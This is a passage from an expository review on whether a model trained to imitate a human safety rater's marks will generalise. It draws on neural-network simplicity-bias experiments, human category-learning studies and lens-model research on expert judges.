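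This is good evidence for step 2 of the four-step argument, because the experimenters changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. However, wide starting weights also put a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and this could affect training in ways other than changing the bias. The explanation also depends on gradient descent choosing each rule that fits the training data roughly as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues compared the two directly for seven inputs and found a close match. They claim only to explain why networks with far more parameters than data generalise at all, and something else may explain why one good network is better than another.

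### What networks learn first

Other experiments that track networks during training show spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. For example, if a rater's severity score depends on the quantity of a chemical stated in an answer, a network will usually learn the score's gradual rise with quantity before it learns any sudden jumps at particular limits.

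*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews related findings on the order in which networks learn statistical patterns. Maria Refinetti and co-authors showed in 2023 that networks first learn differences between the averages of each class, then how features vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. Early in training, a language model's predictions reflect how common each word is, and later how common pairs and then triples of words are. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors in which networks first learned something like a linear model and kept it as they learned more complex functions. An imitator that started from random weights would probably also learn which single words tend to go with "harmful" before it learned which combinations do. This order fits the theoretical result that staircase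 functions are easy to learn.

The order has a mathematical explanation in a simple case, the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no activation functions between them. The relation between inputs and outputs in the training data can be split into separate patterns, each with a strength s. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains that gradient descent, if it starts from small weights, learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. Each takes a time proportional to 1/s, so a pattern four times as strong takes a quarter of the time.

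But the strongest pattern in the data need not be the shortest to describe. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility, for this whole line of research, that networks merely favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in their training data, and that nature, or our way of collecting data, favours patterns that simple statistics can capture. This objection applies to the experiments on the order of learning, but not to those with random weights, which used networks that no data had shaped.

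The two explanations give different predictions for a rater's marks. If frequency determines the order of learning, a network will soon learn a habit that affects every tenth answer, even if the habit takes a page to describe. A one-line rule that applies to one answer in five thousand would come up about twice in the company's ten thousand marks, so the network might never learn it.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

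The networks in these experiments were mostly small and fully connected, with every unit in one layer feeding every unit in the next. Models that imitate judgments about text are usually transformers, which are markedly biased towards functions of low sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* traces this bias to the geometry of the parameters. If a transformer's output depends on many separate parts of a long input, its parameters sit at an isolated point, where even small changes spoil the function. Random weights will rarely land near such a point, and it is hard for training to reach it and stay there.

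Paren tested how well networks learn parity in more than 50,000 training runs. In the basic task, each input had a number of yes/no features, and the label was the parity of a randomly chosen half of them. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer and a fully connected network each learned the parity of 8 features out of 16 and made no errors on new inputs. The examples covered at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, so both must have found something close to the real rule. Ordinary training can therefore learn parity when the number of features is small. There are only 12,870 ways to choose 8 features out of 16. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 out of 22, and the fully connected network needed 80,000 examples to learn that larger task.

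The transformer's results also depended on how many passes it made over its training data. The table shows its accuracy on a parity of 9 features out of 18, first after a fixed 10,000 training steps and then after about 320 passes over the data.

| Training examples | Passes with fixed steps | Accuracy on training examples / new examples, fixed steps | Accuracy on training examples / new examples, 320 passes |
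|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 107 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 32 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

With a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorised the smallest training set but did not have enough steps to fit the largest. With 320 passes over the data, 80,000 examples were enough for a perfect score. More data still slowed learning on harder parities. When the parity depended on 11 of 22 features, the transformer fitted 90% of 24,000 training examples, but only 77% of 240,000 after ten times as many steps. Paren suggests that more varied data might weaken the training signal relative to its noise, but does not test this.

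Then Paren flipped some of the labels at random. The fully connected network often memorised the wrong labels. The transformer was better at ignoring them, but its accuracy fell faster as the number of features grew. Paren attributes both effects to the transformer's stronger simplicity bias. Such a bias is useful for imitators because it filters out slips in raters' marks, but it also makes it harder to learn verdicts that depend on many features jointly.

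In another experiment, five easy cues each matched the label 60% of the time, and a parity always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but in most versions of the experiment they did not use the parity when it involved ten or more features.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network, and Paren gave it a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting.

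### Optimisers and architectures

A company that trains an imitator also has to choose an optimiser, the procedure that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters. Muon is a recent optimiser that trains quickly, and Dragutinović and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, used it. Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters furthest along the strongest patterns, whereas Muon rescales each step to move them equally along all patterns. In deep linear networks, a simplified version of Muon therefore learns all the patterns at the same speed and finishes the weakest first.

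This can make it harder for a network to find structure that different cases share. In one task, seven input sources each encoded the numbers one to four in their own way, and seven output channels all had to produce the same answers. The networks trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel. Those trained with gradient descent learned the common rule and got the other 35 right, while those trained with simplified Muon memorised the pairings they had seen. In another task, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After gradient descent it could also count in steps of −2, almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it did poorly at steps of −2. An imitator faces a similar problem if the company has marks for some topics in English and others in Spanish, and wants it to handle every topic in both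 languages.

Other evidence suggests that less simplicity bias can be an advantage. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, sharpness-aware minimisation spreads early learning more evenly across patterns than gradient descent does. This optimiser computes each step from a slightly worsened copy of the parameters, which steers it away from solutions that small parameter changes would make much worse. But a variant of it took more than six times as long as the standard optimiser to fine-tune a language model.

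They therefore tried to get a similar effect by changing the data. They briefly trained a very small model on a large collection of mathematics problems, picked out the roughly 38% on which its error stayed high, and repeated those in the data. Four pretrained language models, with between 0.6 and 2.7 billion parameters, did better on mathematics tests after fine-tuning on this data, by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating randomly chosen problems made little difference, and repeating easy ones made results worse. These gains are only indirect evidence about simplicity bias, because repeating hard problems might help for some other reason and the proof does not cover these models.

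An image experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues helps reconcile the two sets of results. Each picture contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger pattern, and networks trained with gradient descent relied on it for longer than those trained with Muon. When the pixel was bright, networks trained with gradient descent learned to use the pixel first, and those trained with Muon did better on pictures without it. A strong simplicity bias therefore helps when the function we want is also the dominant pattern in the data, and hurts when another pattern is dominant.

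Architecture also affects which functions a network favours. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked whether one set of built-in preferences suits every task. They replaced a transformer's activation functions, and in some versions part of its attention mechanism, with adjustable curves and tuned these on one task. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On addition and nested arithmetic, the tuned designs learned two to three times as fast as the standard one. But few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and many of the designs did worse on those tasks than a standard transformer.

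On children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and computer code, tuning helped much less. Next-token accuracy on the children's stories usually rose by less than one percentage point. These small gains did transfer between datasets. Standard transformers thus seem well suited to modelling language but badly suited to algorithms. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their models are tiny and that such differences may vanish with more data.

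Step 2 of the argument may therefore hold for only some parts of a rater's job. Based on the sensitivity estimates of Hahn and colleagues, the dividing line would fall roughly between reacting to an answer's tone and checking the doses or steps it gives.

### Short functions that networks find hard

All this evidence concerns what is simple for a network, which can differ from what is short to describe. The identity function, which copies its input, has one of the shortest possible programs. It is also smooth, since changing one digit of the input changes only one digit of the output. Yet a fully connected network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples alone will not reliably copy even ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the training examples never show that the last output digit depends on the last input digit. A program can use one instruction to copy every digit, but the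 network has to learn a separate connection for each, and learning to copy one digit doesn't help it copy another.

Transformers use the same weights at every position, so they can share more of what they learn, but they still have trouble with copying. Teney and colleagues trained a standard transformer to repeat sequences of up to ten items, and it failed completely on longer ones. A different position encoding helped somewhat, and tuned activation functions helped further, but the problem remained.

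Raters have to make this kind of comparison. Suppose a user pastes in a medicine's leaflet and asks for the correct dose. The rater marks the answer harmful if its dose differs from the leaflet's. This rule is short and works for any dose, but a model trained to imitate the rater might instead learn which doses tended to appear in harmful answers. It would then predict the rater's judgments well for familiar medicines but fail on a new one.

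The identity function, palindrome recognition and parity all involve repeating one operation many times. A loop makes the program short, but a network without a loop has to implement each repetition separately. The theoretical limit on P(f) is consistent with networks rarely finding such functions, since it prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that any particular short function is common. Step 3 can therefore fail if a rater's verdict function is very short but is one that networks rarely find.

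### From small networks to raters' marks

An imitator that begins as a pretrained language model does not start from random weights, so the probabilities that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured do not apply to it directly. Which verdict functions it favours depends on how much its pretrained weights must change to produce them. Learning to compare a figure with a leaflet might take only a small change in a model that has seen millions of quotations. A rule about seven binary inputs might be harder for it to learn than for a tiny network built for that task.

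The inputs also differ, since most of the small experiments, like the hardness proofs for parity, treated every combination of features as equally common. Training schedules differ too. Gangavarapu and colleagues made three passes over the data in their fine-tuning runs, compared with 320 in Paren's longer runs. We should not expect Paren's thresholds of 16 or 22 features to carry over to fine-tuning on verdicts.

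Experimenters who use synthetic tasks also choose the target function, so they know how complex it is. They have used this to show that networks do well on simple targets and badly on complex ones, which is evidence for step 2. These experiments don't show whether a rater's judgment is a simple or a complex target.

The finding that training data alone do not determine what a network learns does carry over. Two imitators could agree with all ten thousand of the rater's marks and still differ on new answers because only one was trained with Muon. A company could use this by training several imitators on the same marks with different optimisers or activation functions. Where they disagree about a new answer, the marks have not determined the verdict, and the company can ask the rater. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since the imitators may share a bias that the rater lacks.

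Borrowing the method of repeating hard examples would be riskier. In a collection of mathematics problems, most of the examples that a model learns late are presumably difficult but correct. The marks that an imitator learns late from a rater will include careless mistakes as well as subtle verdicts that the company wants it to learn, and high training error does not distinguish between them.

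## Laboratory studies of how people learn categories

Psychologists have long given people tasks like those researchers give small networks. The objects have a few yes/no features, the experimenter picks a rule that sorts them into two groups, and the learner has to work out the rule from examples. We can then compare the rule's complexity with how hard people find it to learn.

### Six ways to sort eight objects

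Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published the classic study of category learning in 1961. They used eight objects that varied in three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size, and every rule divided the objects into two groups of four. There are 70 such rules, but only six types if we group together rules that differ only in which features or values they use.

The original study had only six participants, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students, 40 for each type, in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student sorted one shape at a time and saw the right answer after each choice, until they had made no errors for 32 trials in a row or had completed 400 trials. The table restates the six types as rules about three of our rater's warning signs and gives the students' average error rate over the 400 trials, assuming that anyone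 who finished early would have made no further errors.

| Type | The answer is harmful if... | Average sensitivity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | it names a dangerous substance | 1 | 1.0% |
| II | it names a substance or gives quantities, but not both | 2 | 3.2% |
| III | it gives quantities (when it lists steps) or names a substance (when it doesn't) | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| IV | it has at least two of the three signs | 1.5 | 6.5% |
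| V | it names a substance, with the verdict reversed when it has neither quantities nor steps | 2 | 7.5% |
| VI | it has an odd number of the signs | 3 | 14.3% |

The order of difficulty matched that of 1961: Type I was easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V with no significant difference between them, and then Type VI. Types IV and VI are three-feature versions of the majority rule and the odd-number rule. People, like networks, find the odd-number rule much harder. They can still learn it. Of the 40 students who tried Type VI, 36 reached the criterion.

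People learn Type II before Type IV, which doesn't fit a preference for low sensitivity. Type II has a higher average sensitivity, and none of its features alone helps predict the category, whereas each feature in Type IV alone predicts it 75% of the time. From the theory of gradient descent, we would therefore expect a network to learn Type IV first. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins suggested that people learn to ignore the third feature, which is irrelevant in Type II. Nosofsky and colleagues note that several models of learning based on similarity between objects predicted the wrong order, and conclude that such models need some way to learn which features deserve attention.

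The advantage of Type II may depend on how easily people can separate an object's features. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, found that people no longer learned Type II more easily than Type IV when the objects were harder to analyse into features. A chatbot's answer is harder to analyse than a striped triangle. A rater who judges by general impression may therefore find rules easy or hard in roughly the same order as a network does, while a rater who uses a checklist may not.

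### Formula length and difficulty

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the harder a concept is to compress, the harder it is to learn. He measured complexity by counting the mentions of features in the shortest formula that picks out the right objects using only "and", "or" and "not". Listing four objects with three features each takes twelve mentions. The shortest formula for Type I has one mention, and the shortest for Type II, "(a and b) or (not a and not b)", has four. Feldman's lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches their order of difficulty.

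He then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features. Participants spent 10 to 20 seconds studying drawings of amoebas, divided into members and non-members of a species, then sorted all the amoebas from memory. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer, and it was higher when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy between concepts. Within the six families of concepts, the fit ranged from 37% to 98%, but some families contain only three types, so a high figure there means little.

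Later work weakened Feldman's result. He had used approximate methods to shorten his formulas, and Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter ones whose lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, give the corrected lengths as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so formula length predicts that Type III is as easy as Type II. They also report that the labelling of the smaller group accounts for almost 20% of the variation in Feldman's data, which leaves only about 30% for formula length.

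The choice of "and", "or" and "not" is also questionable. If the language also has a symbol for "one or the other but not both", Type VI needs only three mentions, the same as Type V, although students made about twice as many errors on Type VI. Formula length depends on the language, as description length does in general, and it predicts difficulty only when the language is suitable.

People's own descriptions of categories suggest that they use a richer language than Feldman's. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment in which participants worked out which positions of three switches turned on a light. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest Boolean formulas. Many used numbers or relations, such as two switches being in the same position, and in a second experiment a description of this sort made an otherwise difficult concept easy. Similarly, a chemist who rates answers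 may grasp as a single idea something a lay rater would need a paragraph to describe. The relevant description length for people, as for pretrained networks, is therefore conditional on what they already know.

Rival theories do about as well as formula length. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour one in which people picture the cases that belong to a concept and merge those that differ only in an irrelevant feature. For example, if a disease always causes fever and a rash, with or without a headache, people merge the case with a headache and the case without one. The number of cases left after merging explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, compared with about 50% for a later measure by Feldman and 42% for a measure based on how similar the cases are.

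On all these theories, people learn more regular concepts more easily, and Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounts well for how people learn regular and irregular categories over two dimensions. This is decent evidence of a human simplicity bias, but its scope is narrow. When Feldman's earlier paper appeared, Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts.

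### Generalisation and psychological distance

The smoothness in step 1 of the argument has its own line of research. Suppose a person eats a mushroom and falls ill. They will avoid mushrooms that look much the same and worry less about ones that look different. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, claimed that this caution falls off exponentially:

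g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here g is the probability that a response to one thing carries over to another, d is the psychological distance between them, and k sets how fast g falls with distance. If g is one half at a distance of 1, it is a quarter at 2 and an eighth at 3.

Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain where the curve comes from. The person assumes that the bad mushroom belongs to some region of bad mushrooms but doesn't know the region's size, shape or exact position. A close look-alike falls inside most of the regions that could contain the first mushroom, while a very different mushroom falls inside only the largest of them. Averaging over the possible regions gives a curve close to an exponential. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, notes that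 exceptions often follow a bell-shaped curve, which is also smooth.

To measure psychological distance, researchers ask people how similar pairs of things are, then use a computer to arrange the things in a space so that similar ones lie close together. Shepard tested the law this way on shapes, speech sounds, colours and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, extended the test to photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They used 214,200 similarity judgments and collected 390,819 answers to questions such as how likely the animal in the second picture is to have a certain (invented) enzyme if the animal in the first has it. With the photographs placed in a four-dimensional space, the correlation between an exponential curve and the judgments averaged 0.96 after correcting for noise.

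This is weaker support for step 1 than it looks, because the method places similar things close together, which guarantees some decline with distance. The test is whether a few dimensions are enough and whether the curve has the predicted shape. Marjieh and colleagues also averaged over many people, and an average can be smooth when individual judgments are not. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, point out that Shepard derived the law only for generalising from one known example to one new one, while a rater has usually seen thousands.

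The space also depends on the question people are asked. Judgments of similarity and judgments about enzymes correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Part of that gap is probably noise, since each pair got only about nine ratings per question, but people may also compare vegetables differently when they think about enzymes. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, add that even for pure tones, psychologists disagree about what the internal space looks like and whether it exists. An imitator can use the smoothness of a rater's verdicts only if its features place the same answers close together as the rater does, and Shepard's law does not guarantee this.

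### Rules, exceptions and remembered examples

In *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) proposed that people form simple logical rules and memorise the occasional exception. Their model, RULEX, involves chance, so two people who see the same examples can settle on different rules. A student learning Type IV might start with "squares go left", notice that it fails for two of the eight shapes, and remember those two. If raters learn this way, the verdict function can be described by a short rule plus a list of exceptions, each of which makes the description longer.

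The ALCOVE model explains category learning without rules. In this model, a person stores every example as a point in a psychological space and sorts a new object by its distance from the stored ones, with learned weights on the features. ALCOVE gave the best overall fit to the learning curves of the 120 students. A person who judges this way has a smooth verdict function with a long description, because the description must include the remembered examples. In a later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, Feldman acknowledges that most current theories of concept learning rely on stored examples. The laboratory evidence therefore supports smoothness more firmly than it supports short rules, but the four-step argument does not separate the two.

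The order in which people learn individual objects does not easily distinguish the two accounts. In Type IV, the object with all three signs and the object with none fit every one-feature rule, so someone who starts with such a rule gets them right early. Each object's three nearest neighbours are also in its group, so someone who remembers examples gets them right early too. The students did learn these central objects first, and every model that Nosofsky and colleagues fitted to the data predicted this.

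### The Oxford comparison of people and networks

In *From simple to complex*, a short conference paper from the University of Oxford, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same task. They recruited 87 people online to sort eight cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Under each sorting rule, at least one feature alone predicted the labels better than chance, but no single feature predicted them all. Participants saw the eight bees in random order 48 times, for 384 trials, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. They then sorted bees with one feature hidden, without feedback.

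The network had three inputs, one layer of 20 hidden ReLU units and one output. It started from small random weights and learned the same labels. The team averaged its results over 1,000 runs. Both the people and the network learned the central bees faster than the others.

The second measurement matters more because this order has more than one explanation. Early in training, a person's choices could reflect guessing or a very complicated rule, and the raw answers don't show which. Rubruck and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model to each participant's choices. The model represents the participant as moving between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of calling each bee good, and estimates which state the participant was in for each choice. They then computed the sensitivity of the labelling in each state. This sensitivity rose during training, as did the sensitivity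 of the networks' outputs.

Some rise in average sensitivity was almost inevitable, because anyone who moves from a one-feature rule to the majority rule goes from 1 to 1.5. The more informative result is that people passed through a simple stage when they could have memorised the bees one by one. The requirement that a single feature must help also excludes Types II and VI. The study therefore could not have detected the mismatch in Type II, where human learning departs most clearly from what sensitivity predicts.

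For the hidden-feature test, the team analyzed only problems where any of the three features could have served as the first rule, as in Type IV, and only participants who scored above 87.5% in the last five blocks. This left twenty people. The more a person had relied on a feature during learning, the more their choices followed it when another feature was hidden. Rubruck and colleagues report no effect size, and they did not give the networks this test.

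Under a majority rule with one of three features hidden, the answer is certain when the two visible features agree and undetermined when they disagree. Someone who fully understood the rule would still have to break the tie somehow, and could follow an old habit without losing accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show that these people still believed the simple rule. It does suggest that a rater may fall back on the first cue they learned when a case is ambiguous, such as when an answer names a substance but leaves the quantity vague.

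### How far the results apply to raters

A rater's training period is the closest match to these experiments. Some companies have new raters mark practice answers and then show them the correct marks, much as the Oxford team had participants classify bees and then showed them the correct categories. A new rater would plausibly pick up one cue first and the exceptions later. Exceptions should also take raters longer to learn than they took the participants, because a rater seldom sees the same answer twice, while the participants saw each bee 48 times.

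The comparison with laboratory studies gets weaker after training. Open-ended text has no fixed list of three features, and deciding whether an answer "gives quantities" in a usable form may be most of the rater's task. Raters aren't told whether each mark was right, and for many answers reasonable people would disagree about that. Raters also draw on a lifetime of knowledge, whereas laboratory participants start with no opinions about which cartoon bees are good.

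People can start slowly on complex rules and still learn them. The 20 participants in the hidden-feature test had gone beyond their first rule, and most students mastered even the odd-number rule within 400 trials. An experienced rater may likewise have learned many exceptions over the years. An imitator trained on that rater's marks will probably start with simple rules too, and if the company has too few marks to train it further, it will judge the way the rater did as a beginner.

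## Statistical models of expert judges

The participants in those experiments were beginners learning a rule that an experimenter had chosen. Professionals such as doctors and loan officers already have their own ways of judging, and since the 1960s psychologists have tried to recover these by fitting simple equations that imitate their past judgments. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using linear models to find out how corn judges reach their verdicts.

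Suppose our rater now scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very dangerous). A researcher takes 200 scored answers and records which of the five warning signs each one shows. Psychologists call such features cues. Linear regression finds the cue weights that bring the weighted sum closest to the rater's scores. It might give four points for naming a substance, two for quantities and smaller amounts for the other signs. The rule is linear because quantities add two points whether or not the answer names a substance. The rule may predict the scores well even if the rater never adds up points.

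### The lens model equation

The lens model, which comes from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, also includes the outcome that the judge is trying to predict. For our rater, this could be the harm an answer would do if someone followed it. The researcher fits one linear rule to the rater's scores and another to the outcomes, using the same cues for both. The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

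r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the linear rule fitted to them.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the linear rule fitted to them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two linear rules.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two linear rules.

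Rs and C are the terms that bear on simplicity. Rs² is the share of the variation in the judgments that a linear rule reproduces, so a high Rs means that the verdict function is mostly a sum of separate contributions from the cues. A rater who followed the odd-number rule perfectly would have an Rs of zero if all combinations of signs were equally common. C is positive when the judge knows something relevant that the linear rule misses, such as an interaction between cues or an unrecorded cue.

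Neither Rs nor C cleanly measures how complicated a judge's rule is. Rs is low if the judge follows a complicated rule, but also if the judge is inconsistent. C reflects only departures from the linear rule that help predict the outcome. Suppose the rater gives a high score to any answer that mentions both a weapon and a foreign city, although such answers are no more dangerous than others. An imitator would have to learn this consistent interaction between two cues, but C would be close to zero.

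### Averages across studies

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined almost 320,000 judgments from 78 papers. These covered 259 environments, meaning combinations of a task and the conditions under which people did it. The table gives the working paper's averages, which may differ slightly from those in the published version (2008) because that version covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

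| Term | Mean | Standard deviation between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (r) | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Match between the two linear rules (G) | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Linear predictability of the outcome (Re) | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Linear predictability of the judge (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Agreement beyond the linear rules (C) | 0.05 | 0.16 |

An Rs of 0.80 means that a linear rule reproduces 64% of the variation in a typical judge's verdicts. The other 36% could be noise or structure that a linear rule misses. A perfectly consistent judge who took a majority vote over a large number of yes/no signs would also have an Rs of about 0.80, because the separate effects of the signs account for about 64% of the variation in a majority vote. Rs also varies widely, from 0.29 in one environment to 1.00 in another.

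We can separate noise from structure if judges assess the same cases twice. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, tried to correct earlier results for this kind of measurement error. They cite an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. If each judgment is a stable opinion plus random error, no predictor can correlate above √0.78, or about 0.88, with a single round of judgments, a limit called the noise ceiling. A linear rule that has a correlation of 0.80 with those judgments would then account for 0.64/0.78, or about 82%, of the stable variation. This estimate is rough because the two correlations come from different studies, and it is probably too high because regression weights fit the judgments used to estimate them better than new ones.

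The remaining fifth or so of the stable variation could come from interactions or from unrecorded cues. The low average for C does not establish how large C really is, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered a zero wherever a paper did not report it. Their average was also much higher in the 27 environments with expert judges (0.17) than in the 200 with novices (0.03). Most of the environments were laboratory tasks, so the overall mean mainly describes novices.

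Kaufmann and colleagues looked at 49 tasks in which judges received no feedback, as is common in professional life. Correction raised average accuracy from 0.39 to 0.45 and the match between the two linear rules from 0.63 to 0.77. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.96 for weather forecasters predicting temperature, but about zero for predictions of which prison inmates would become violent. The analysis left out C because earlier work had put its average at only 0.08, so the corrected figures don't measure how much judges add to a linear rule.

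### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed judgments that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. They rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, in roughly equal numbers. The clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should do badly.

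Goldberg fitted a linear rule with 11 weights to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses on average, and the models' predictions averaged 0.31. The model was more accurate than the clinician for 25 of the 29 clinicians, and no clinician did much better than their own model. The best clinician reached 0.39 and the best model 0.43. A linear rule fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so even the best linear rule using the 11 scores left a lot of uncertainty.

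The models did not need many examples. Goldberg also built them from a tenth of the profiles, about 86, and compared them with the clinicians on the other 775. The models were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons. According to Dawes, regression weights start to predict new cases better than equal weights when there are about 15 to 20 examples per cue, or at most 220 for 11 cues. By the same rule of thumb, the company's ten thousand marks would be enough for about 500 cues. So if a rater's verdicts are close to a weighted sum of known features, step 4 of the four-step argument is easy to satisfy.

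### Why a model can be more accurate than its judge

A clinician who sees the same profile twice may rate it differently because of tiredness or distraction. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only lower accuracy. A linear rule fitted to hundreds of ratings averages out most of these fluctuations and always gives the same profile the same rating. Researchers use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with such a model.

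The lens model equation shows when bootstrapping helps. The model's own accuracy is G·Re, because it follows its rule perfectly and contains nothing beyond it. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives the model's advantage:

G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The first term is what the model gains by being consistent, and the second is what it loses by dropping the judge's other knowledge. Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, which gives the model an advantage of roughly 0.03. In one group of 181 patients, C was 0.19 and the clinicians did better than their models, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.13.

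Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also removes noise. The averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical clinician's or the typical model's. A linear model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had left little noise for the model to remove, so the model gained less from consistency than it lost by discarding the clinicians' other knowledge.

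Later studies mostly agree with Goldberg, although the models' advantage is small. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that models were more accurate than judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07 in correlation. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the uncertainty range for experts included zero. Correcting for measurement error raised the overall advantage to 0.23 in a subset of the studies, but that figure depends on assumptions about how reliable the judges were.

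Bootstrapping removes random errors but keeps systematic ones. Goldberg quotes a warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgments will also weight that information wrongly. A model of our rater, who habitually marks any mention of a weapon as harmful, would include that habit as a weight.

### Complicated rules that look linear

In an experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, which both Goldberg and Dawes discuss, participants learned to estimate the value of ellipses. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were numbers for the ellipse's size, shape and greyness. Every term in this formula multiplies two features, but an equally weighted sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value, so it captured about 94% of the variation. After training, one participant's estimates had a correlation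 of 0.84 with the true value, and a linear model of those estimates had a correlation of 0.89.

A sum works well here because the features have positive values, so raising any one of them always raises the formula's output. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone, meaning that raising a cue always moves the output in the same direction, whatever the values of the other cues. If i, j and k could each be only +1 or −1, the same formula would be uncorrelated with their sum. A high Rs is therefore evidence that a judge's rule is roughly monotone over the cases in the study, but it doesn't show that the judge treats the cues independently.

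This is still useful evidence for step 1. A linear rule would predict a judge badly if the verdict depended mainly on parities of several cues, which are the functions hardest to learn by gradient descent. The studies make it unlikely that their judges' verdicts depended mainly on such parities, though a smaller part of the verdict could still be hard to learn.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tested whether the judges' weights mattered. For each of five tasks, they built 10,000 linear rules that gave each cue a random weight with the correct sign. The table gives the correlation of each method's predictions with the actual outcomes.

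| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
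| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both in every task. Knowing which cues matter, and in which direction, was enough to match the models of the judges, so the success of bootstrapping does not show that regression had extracted a subtle skill from the judges. But these figures measure agreement with the outcomes, so they don't show that random weights would predict an individual judge's verdicts equally well.

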